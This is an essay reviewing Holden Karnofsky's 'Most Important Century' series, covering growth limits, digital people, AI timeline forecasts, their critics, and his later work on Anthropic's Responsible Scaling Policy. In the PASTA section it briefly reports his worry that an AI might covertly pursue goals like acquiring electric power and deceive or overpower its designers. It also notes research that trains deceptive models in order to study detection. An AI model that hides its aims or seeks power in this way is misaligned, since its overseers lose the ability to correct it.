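The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky worked out what would happen if it kept growing at 2%, roughly the recent rate in the United States:

- At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, since 1.02³⁵ is about 2.
- After 8,200 years, or some 234 doublings, it is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.
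- The highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way is 4.5 × 10¹² times the mass of the sun, or about 9 × 10⁴² kilograms. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, the galaxy would contain about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms.

Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's. People could not fetch atoms from outside the galaxy in that time without traveling faster than light.

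Growth at today's rate must therefore end. It could slow down (stagnation), end in disaster (collapse), or speed up until it reaches the limits of what is possible (explosion). An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

The size of an economy measures value, though, not matter, so some readers objected that creative people could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky replied to them separately in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. In the original post, he had already allowed that technology might someday support several of today's economies per atom, but only by transforming human life far more than all of history has so far. That is enough for his argument, because such a future would not look like steady growth as we know it either.

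The bigger gap is timing. The limit is 8,200 years away, so growth could slow gradually over several millennia, and the calculation alone doesn't show which of the three outcomes will happen or when. Some readers told Karnofsky, in effect, that the issue could wait a few thousand years. He replied in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tried to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. That may be a useful habit, but it gives no reason to expect a change by 2100. For that, he needed a mechanism that could speed up growth.

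### More minds, more ideas

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky borrowed a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly makes a copy of whoever steps inside. In standard economic models, output depends on labor, capital (machines, energy and so on) and productivity. Extra people add labor, and they also have ideas that raise productivity. If higher output in turn leads to more people, the economy has a loop that feeds itself:

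more people → more ideas → more output → more people

In his illustration, two people start with two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, which brings it to eight units, enough to support eight people. Those eight people then have one idea each. Even if good ideas have become harder to find and each multiplies production by only 1.5, output rises to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough for 205 people. Growth keeps accelerating as long as the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

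Karnofsky thought the world economy had worked roughly like this for most of history. A couple of hundred years ago, in what historians call the demographic transition, people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then made people wealthier instead of more numerous. This broke the loop, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. A Duplicator would restore the loop, because copying an adult doesn't take the years and effort that raising a child does.

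Digital people could have the same effect. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky described a computer simulation of a particular person that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to it as that person would. Like other software, digital people could copy themselves instantly, and they might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain. A digital person stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, and keep the most successful. One curious about meditation could have a copy practice it for years, at high speed, and report back.

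Whoever controlled a virtual environment could free its inhabitants from hunger, disease and violence, or hold almost unlimited power over them. This control led Karnofsky to the idea of lock-in, a state in which a society's main features become stable for an extremely long time. Digital people need not age or die, and a dictator with access to the source code could program the environment to reset to an earlier state whenever someone was about to take over. A wiser community could use the same method to protect human rights permanently.

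Karnofsky mostly assumed that digital people would be conscious, have human rights and be able to do most human jobs. Philosophers disagree about whether they would be conscious. Robert Long's *Digital people* (2022) discussed both Karnofsky's argument, which starts by imagining that a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with digital equivalents, and the opposing view that a brain's chemistry and fine biological detail may be essential to how it works. The growth argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since an unconscious copy that had good ideas would restore the loop just as well. But a galaxy full of simulations that felt nothing would matter far less morally.

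### PASTA

AI might restore the loop without anyone first learning to simulate a brain. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky introduced PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and could be narrower than artificial general intelligence.

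Karnofsky explained how developers might use the methods of 2021 to build an AI that could do the work of scientists. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, started by playing random moves against itself and adjusted its internal connections after each win or loss. In principle, an AI could learn to advance science in a similar way, by reading papers and designing experiments while human judges scored its progress. Karnofsky considered this wildly impractical. He expected developers to train separate systems to write papers, check them for errors and manage other systems, until together they could do everything that had once required a scientist.

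PASTA systems could then generate ideas for making more and better PASTA systems, which would generate further ideas. Karnofsky argued that the AI of 2021 had set off no such explosion because it still depended on humans for some of the steps, and the number of humans was growing slowly.

In 2012, Karnofsky had expected that intelligence and good behavior would probably go together, but he no longer did. He wrote that an AI trained by trial and error might develop aims that its designers did not intend and could not see. For example, a system might learn that it earned reward whenever it gained control of more electric power, and begin to pursue electric power for its own sake. The designers might not discover this until the system was strong enough to deceive or defeat them.

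### The forecast

So far the argument is only that the distant future could arrive quickly if someone builds PASTA. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The first figure had barely changed since 2016, but readers could now examine the reasoning behind it in several long reports by Open Philanthropy's staff.

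Karnofsky preferred to track a measurable underlying factor rather than extrapolate from how impressive AI seemed. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he pointed out that computers had beaten the best chess players long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat, and that researchers he knew disagreed radically about which results mattered. A person watching a pot might similarly track its temperature, because water shows no sign of bubbling at 150°F but will bubble at 212°F.

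In the report that influenced Karnofsky most, Ajeya Cotra chose to measure computing power. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* summarizes her question as when it will be affordable to train a model as big as a human brain, by crude trial and error, to do the hardest things humans do.

The cost depends partly on the size of the model. Cotra treated a model's adjustable parameters as roughly equivalent to synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, had 175 billion parameters, less than 1% as many. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks were less efficient.

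The cost also depends on how long the task takes. A model needs a huge number of attempts to learn, and a million attempts at an hour-long task cost far more than a million at a one-second task. But it may be possible to break long tasks into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time. Reviewers found this part of the report the most contentious.

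If each attempt took days, weeks or months of thinking, training the model in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that computing would get cheaper and that AI companies' budgets for a single model would eventually exceed $1 trillion. She calculated when budgets would cover the cost under many assumptions, and combined the results into a probability for each year. Even if developers needed as many computations as all the animal brains in history had performed, a deliberately extreme assumption, the chance by 2100 was about 50%.

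| Forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds |
| Cotra | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |

The 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues covered 352 researchers. Its results agree well with the other two rows, but Karnofsky doubted that the respondents had thought hard about their answers. Respondents asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a median date of about 2061. Others, asked when machines could fully automate all occupations, gave about 2138, although the two events should come close together.

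The argument therefore depends mostly on Cotra's method, which treats computing power as the main obstacle. Developers might have enough computing power and still lack some essential idea, or find no way to give a model millions of attempts at doing science. On the other hand, a clever new method could make the brute-force calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky thought Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early. He later wrote, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he valued the method for the range of plausible dates it gave. Used that way, it supports "probably this century" much better than it supports 2060.

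### How much proof the claim needs

In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky also asked how strong the evidence had to be, and considered the objection that any given century is unlikely to be the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on how humans are defined. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million.

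He replied that a civilization with billions of years ahead of it must be near its beginning now. If humanity will start to settle the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, each century in that period has on average a 1-in-1,000 chance of being when settlement starts. His figure of 15–30% is still 150 to 300 times higher. To support it, he pointed out that the economy had grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it had taken people well under 100 years to go from the first programmable computers to machines that could recognize speech. These facts make the present century a better candidate than most, but he did not calculate how much better.

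Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence while using as little information about AI as possible. He started from the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The simplest answer, Laplace's rule of succession, gives something that has failed N times a 1/(N + 2) chance of succeeding on the next attempt. If each year since 1956, when AI research began, counts as one failure, the rule gives about a 19% chance of success within the 15 years after 2021. After 1,000 years of failure, the chance of success within 15 years would be about 1.5%. So a few decades without success are only weak evidence that success is far away.

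Davidson adapted such methods and also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computation. His best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky called these figures lower than his own but "not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is almost four times Davidson's figure. Davidson's numbers may be somewhat low for transformative AI, which could arrive without general intelligence. Even so, a reader who starts from them needs to trust Cotra's method a good deal to reach Karnofsky's estimates.

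Another objection is that the world economy does not change that fast. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to thousands of years of economic data and projected it forward. On this curve, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If the first doubling took 100 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years. Roodman's curve reaches infinity between 2043 and 2065, which in practice means growth as fast as physical limits allow.

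Roodman asked people to read this projection loosely. His model could not fully account for an event as sudden as the industrial revolution, and he recognized that falling birth rates might hold growth back. Scholars also dispute whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped between separate eras. In a second report, Davidson concluded that explosive growth of more than 30% a year was plausible by 2100, but so was stagnation. The economic history is therefore weak evidence that explosive growth is coming, though it removes one reason to rule it out.

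Karnofsky also addressed the objection that enthusiasts have always said AI was imminent. He relied on a study by Luke Muehlhauser, who had replied to him for the Institute in 2012 and had since joined Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

### Acting without expert agreement

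Karnofsky still saw no academic field that covered forecasting transformative AI, since it draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history. He thought relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

He sympathized with people who found the discussion too small, homogeneous and insular, but he gave three reasons not to wait for a consensus. A consensus might come too late, as it would have for someone who ignored COVID-19 in January 2020 because the hospitals were not yet full. Publishing the argument was the best way he knew to attract a decisive rebuttal. And a person who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem. He had made a similar argument for hits-based giving in 2016.

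His colleagues tested the argument more thoroughly than he had in 2016. They sent the reports on biological anchors, priors and explosive growth to outside specialists and published the reviews, some of which disagreed on significant points. An outside check, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found that his probabilities were reasonable given the reports and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. Still, Karnofsky disclosed that he was co-chief executive of the organization that produced most of this research. Reviewers could catch errors in each report, but his staff had largely chosen which questions to study.

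### The weak points and the call to vigilance

In the autumn Karnofsky wrote about what he considered the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he admitted that automating 99% of research might have far smaller effects than automating all of it. AI systems might design experiments but be unable to run them or get regulators' permission, and even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for results. If the steps that AI could not shorten took up half of a research project's time, making every other step instantaneous would only double the project's speed.

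He replied that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. Continued AI improvements to computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, since these could supply the energy and materials to build more of one another. He expected closer study to support him, but conceded that he had not shown in detail how AI would get past the bottlenecks. This is a serious gap, because the explosion in growth depends on closing the feedback loop, and a human step that nobody can speed up would prevent that.

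The other weak point was lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky called his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth report supported it. Technology might remove many things that now destabilize societies, such as aging, death and natural disasters, but he accepted that competition between societies could still change them. That would most weaken the second part of his claim, because people in this century could no longer count on shaping the next billion years. Even then, AI could still displace humans as the main force in the world.

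Karnofsky ended the main series on September 14 with *Call to vigilance* (2021). He thought that many of the obvious steps might make matters worse and that it was hard to tell which, so he did not close with the call to action that is usual in writing about a neglected problem. He described his mood as a mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance. He asked readers who found the argument convincing to take whatever actions were clearly good already, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came, rather than rush to do something and then move on.

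## How readers answered the series, and how its claims have fared

The series first reached a sympathetic audience. In August 2021, while Karnofsky was still publishing it, he discussed it at length with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice organization that names Open Philanthropy as its largest financial supporter. He told Wiblin that Open Philanthropy had been making large decisions about money and staff because of a belief that few people shared and nobody had set out clearly in one place. He wanted skeptics to be able to read the reasoning and criticize it.

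A much larger audience heard the argument in October, through The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021). Klein told listeners he had a lot of trouble believing some of the predictions, but thought it useful to widen the range of futures one is willing to consider.

Karnofsky also posted the series on LessWrong, where he had published his case against the Institute nine years earlier, and some effective altruists recommended it to newcomers as an introduction to AI safety. In March 2022 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, tweeted a list of disagreements with an email about transformative AI that Karnofsky had sent to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky called the response thoughtful but stood by nearly everything he had written, and attributed most of the disagreement to the email's brevity.

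### Complaints about rigor

Some of the harshest criticism came from effective altruists who thought the series wasn't rigorous enough for such a large claim. They objected that Karnofsky never explained how to compare the importance of two centuries. In his fuller definition, he calls this century the most important because humans may stop being the main force in world events. That is a reason to believe the claim, but not a test that readers could also apply to the century of the industrial revolution.

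The critics also noticed that he seemed relaxed about whether the title was true. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase as a wake-up call, and that he would still think the general idea "importantly right" if this turned out not to be the most important century. He could therefore answer a refutation of one version of the claim by saying he had meant another.

Critics also disliked the style. Karnofsky repeatedly called his thesis wild or wacky, which can weaken a reader's doubts in advance, and he described digital people and galactic civilizations in vivid detail. Such detail makes a story easier to picture and therefore easier to believe, even though each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

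The economist Philip Trammell has described a related trap in long informal arguments. If an argument has ten steps and readers have a 10% chance of rejecting each one, about 65% of readers will reject at least one step. Yet about 90% of people will think any particular objection is mistaken. Believers can therefore answer every skeptic individually and still be wrong to ignore how many skeptics there are.

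Karnofsky has a good answer to part of this. He wrote the posts as a plain summary of long technical reports and never claimed that the posts were as rigorous as possible. He also multiplied the probabilities of the main steps instead of treating the whole story as one plausible picture. His forecast of transformative AI has dates and probabilities, so it does not depend on what "most important" means. But the series never properly makes the comparison between centuries that its title asserts. He could have made nearly the same case for action by saying that AI might, within a few decades, permanently change who runs the world.

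### Whether this century stands out

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, answered him in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, arguing that any such claim starts from a very low prior probability.

Karnofsky had replied to this objection in the series by pointing to signs that the present century is unusual, such as its rapid economic growth. Some critics thought he was arguing that people should be more willing to believe unlikely things when the times are strange enough. That would be a bad argument, because if the future is very uncertain, transformative AI could come much later than expected as easily as much sooner.

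In a January 2023 interview, Patel asked Karnofsky whether the strangeness of our time was meant to make transformative AI seem more likely. Karnofsky replied that his central claim was about AI, and that the posts about a strange time only answered the objection that this claim was too odd to be true. Once readers saw how unusual the period already was, he said, the argument about AI required only "a moderate quantitative update".

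Whether the update is moderate depends on the starting point. To go from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to Karnofsky's lower figure of 15%, a person needs evidence about 176 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From a prior of 1 in 10 million, the evidence must be about 1.8 million times as likely. But if facts about growth and technology had already narrowed the candidates to 20 equally likely centuries, the evidence about AI would need to be only about three times as likely.

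So MacAskill's objection is strong against someone who starts with all of history, but much weaker against someone who has already narrowed down the candidate centuries. Fast growth narrows them down, but it also leaves the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and perhaps the twenty-second. To choose this century from these, Karnofsky has to rely on his forecast of when AI will arrive.

### Yudkowsky against biological anchors

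In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the report behind that forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Unlike most critics, he thought the report's dates were too late. His essay is an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky thought people could foresee that such AI would come eventually, but he also thought they almost never manage to predict when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away.

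His main objection was that brains and computers use computing power so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. If developers reached AGI by an unknown method, Cotra's estimates of parameters and training runs might not correspond to anything in the finished system. He also cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always place powerful AI about 30 years away; Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050.

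Karnofsky replied later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked the assumption that developers would use the methods of 2020, but that Cotra had not assumed this. She had estimated when developers could afford one very expensive method, and reasoned that by then somebody would probably have succeeded with it or a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore saw her estimate as a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI would take.

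This works only if the compute-intensive method can succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that it could. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly what he expected of GPT-4. He called the opposite assumption tentative and probably false, and Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version of it was "tentative and probably true". This was their main disagreement, and neither had much evidence for his side in 2021.

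Karnofsky responded to Platt's Law by pointing out that his own median was about 40 years away, while some people he knew had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec, arguing that if transformative AI arrived around 2060, Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 would look much better than the common view that it was nowhere close. It would look better still on Yudkowsky's shorter timeline. This is a fair defense of the general approach, but it gives little support to the accuracy of any particular date.

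Some readers thought Karnofsky had still missed the deepest point, that evolution and human engineers search for intelligence so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one search from the other. Others doubted that the two sides disagreed very much. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, though the blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, noted that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Karnofsky conceded that the method gave people who already expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

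Later models in the GPT family have gone far beyond GPT-4, which weakens Yudkowsky's case that the approach would stall, although developers have also changed how they train the models, so this doesn't cleanly test his claim. Karnofsky thought it "off" to be confident that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040, and so far none has. His preference for a late date looks weaker, because he told Yudkowsky that his main argument against shorter timelines was the lack of strong arguments for them, and there are now more.

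### Would growth really explode?

Klein objected that growth usually depends on materials and on events in the real world. Houses need wood, and a new drug needs human trials, however many clever ideas an AI has. He also asked whether faster growth would simply use up the planet faster.

Karnofsky told The New York Times that AI systems need far less than people do. They run on computers, which need metal, electricity and cooling, all of which he said were abundant in space. He accepted that drug trials might always take years, but thought AI could produce a very large number of candidates to test at once. He added that if this new wealth could not improve human lives, the change would still be enormous, and "really bad news".

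This last reply supports the claim that AI could displace humans, because a fast-growing population of machines could do that without building houses for people. It gives much less support to the claim that the economy as people now measure it would grow explosively. Even the machines would need time to build factories and power stations before they could reach the materials in space.

A narrower objection is that even if AI could do all the work of AI researchers, it might still have to wait for computers to run its experiments. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky asked listeners to imagine a company that hires a million copies of its few dozen best researchers but gets no extra computers. He thought the company would reorganize itself around ideas that need little computing. He also pointed to the huge salaries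 that Meta was then offering AI researchers, which suggested that talent still limited progress.

The salaries show that one more excellent researcher is worth a great deal to a company, but not what the millionth researcher would be worth when all of them are waiting for the same machines. Assuming AI could match human AI researchers, Karnofsky himself gave only a 50% chance that the next six to 12 months would bring at least as much progress as several earlier years.

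Wiblin then objected that ideas get harder to find. The number of researchers has grown greatly over the past 50 years, yet progress has, if anything, slowed. Karnofsky agreed that discoveries become harder as a field matures. Galileo learned basic physics by rolling balls down slopes, whereas physicists now need giant colliders. But he expected AI to increase the number of researchers by far more than the past 50 years had, enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

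That may be right about the first burst of progress, but a lasting explosion also depends on how quickly further gains become harder. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will arrive in three quarters of the time, and progress will speed up. If it takes three times as much work, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down. Karnofsky's reply does not establish which case is closer to the truth.

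He has never ruled out the simplest alternative, that growth slows. He told Klein this was a serious possibility, and probably the default unless AI took over the human part of the loop.

### The evidence up to December 2026

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2036 at more than 10%. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and even in 2036 the result may be weak evidence of how good it was. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, someone who gave it a 10% chance will have done almost as well as someone who gave it 1%, since they thought this outcome 90% and 99% likely, respectively. If it has arrived, the first person will have given the event ten times the probability that the second did.

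AI has since begun to do some of the work Karnofsky included in his definition of PASTA. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Many readers in 2021 would have found it hard to believe that machines would do this within five years.

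These results are strong evidence that AI can produce original ideas in a demanding field. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. Karnofsky had also warned in the series against judging how close transformative AI was by how impressive the latest systems seemed, so by his own standard the proofs are weaker evidence of when AI will do everything else than of what it can do now.

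The leading AI companies are a better place to look for the feedback loop he described. AI now writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research. In July 2025 Karnofsky thought AI was still worse than a good human team at research and development. He recommended watching AI research in particular, because companies were already trying as hard as they could to automate it and could measure their results. Their progress since then fits the series, although the loop isn't closed while people still have to do part of the work.

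Research on programmers shows how much the remaining steps can matter. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Roughly this gap would appear if writing code took a little over a third of the time needed for a release and nothing else got faster. Karnofsky had listed this kind of bottleneck among the weak points of his case, though ordinary software firms may differ from laboratories that reorganize themselves around AI.

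Forecasters also still disagree about the timing. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), assuming it happens this century. The panel answered before that autumn's proofs.

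These dates are evidence against the view that the matter is nearly settled, but not against Karnofsky's estimate of about a 50% chance by 2060. The milestones also differ, since AI might automate most of science while some lawyers or teachers were still better at their jobs than AI. The panel's dates also leave out the possibility that the milestone isn't reached this century. In 2021 Karnofsky had to persuade people that such a change could happen within their lifetimes, a claim that is now fairly ordinary among forecasters.

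### Karnofsky at Anthropic

In 2023 Karnofsky narrowed his own work to AI, and in 2024 he left Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, had given him a large financial stake in the company.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he rated humanity's handling of advanced AI "pretty close to a 0" out of 10. He still thought a good outcome was about as likely as a bad one if people stayed this reckless. He had also become much more optimistic about what safety researchers could accomplish, and listed 39 projects he wanted to see, such as training deceptive AI models to learn how to detect deception. In 2011 he had said it was too early for such work, but he now thought researchers could test whether their solutions to these problems worked.

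Karnofsky defended working for Anthropic, a company that was racing to build AI. He thought that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because many of the remaining companies did not want to slow down. He may well be right, but his argument depends on his reading of competitors' motives, and it is a convenient belief for someone with his stake in Anthropic.

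Karnofsky's main task at Anthropic was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company should have in place before it trained or released more capable models. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In 2026 he led a rewrite, which he explained in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new version dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Instead, the company would publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk, with some outside review.

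He gave the example of May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, and so introduced stronger protections. More than nine months later, even after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm. Staff also felt pressure to conclude that a model was below the next threshold, because the old policy required safeguards for a model that reached it, and they could not build those in time without a long pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this incentive as one of the company's reasons for changing the policy.

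The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. On LessWrong, one reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to hold the company to the policy, but thought Karnofsky himself had been consistent. Another disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

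The original 2023 proposal already allowed a company to continue if its rivals would not stop, so Karnofsky did not invent that exception afterwards. But he accepted that Anthropic had given people the impression of a firm promise. People who relied on that impression have a fair complaint, even if the new policy turns out to reduce risk more. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

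In the February post, Karnofsky also reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that AI would, within two years, reach the policy's highest threshold for AI research and development. He gave no new date of his own for transformative AI.
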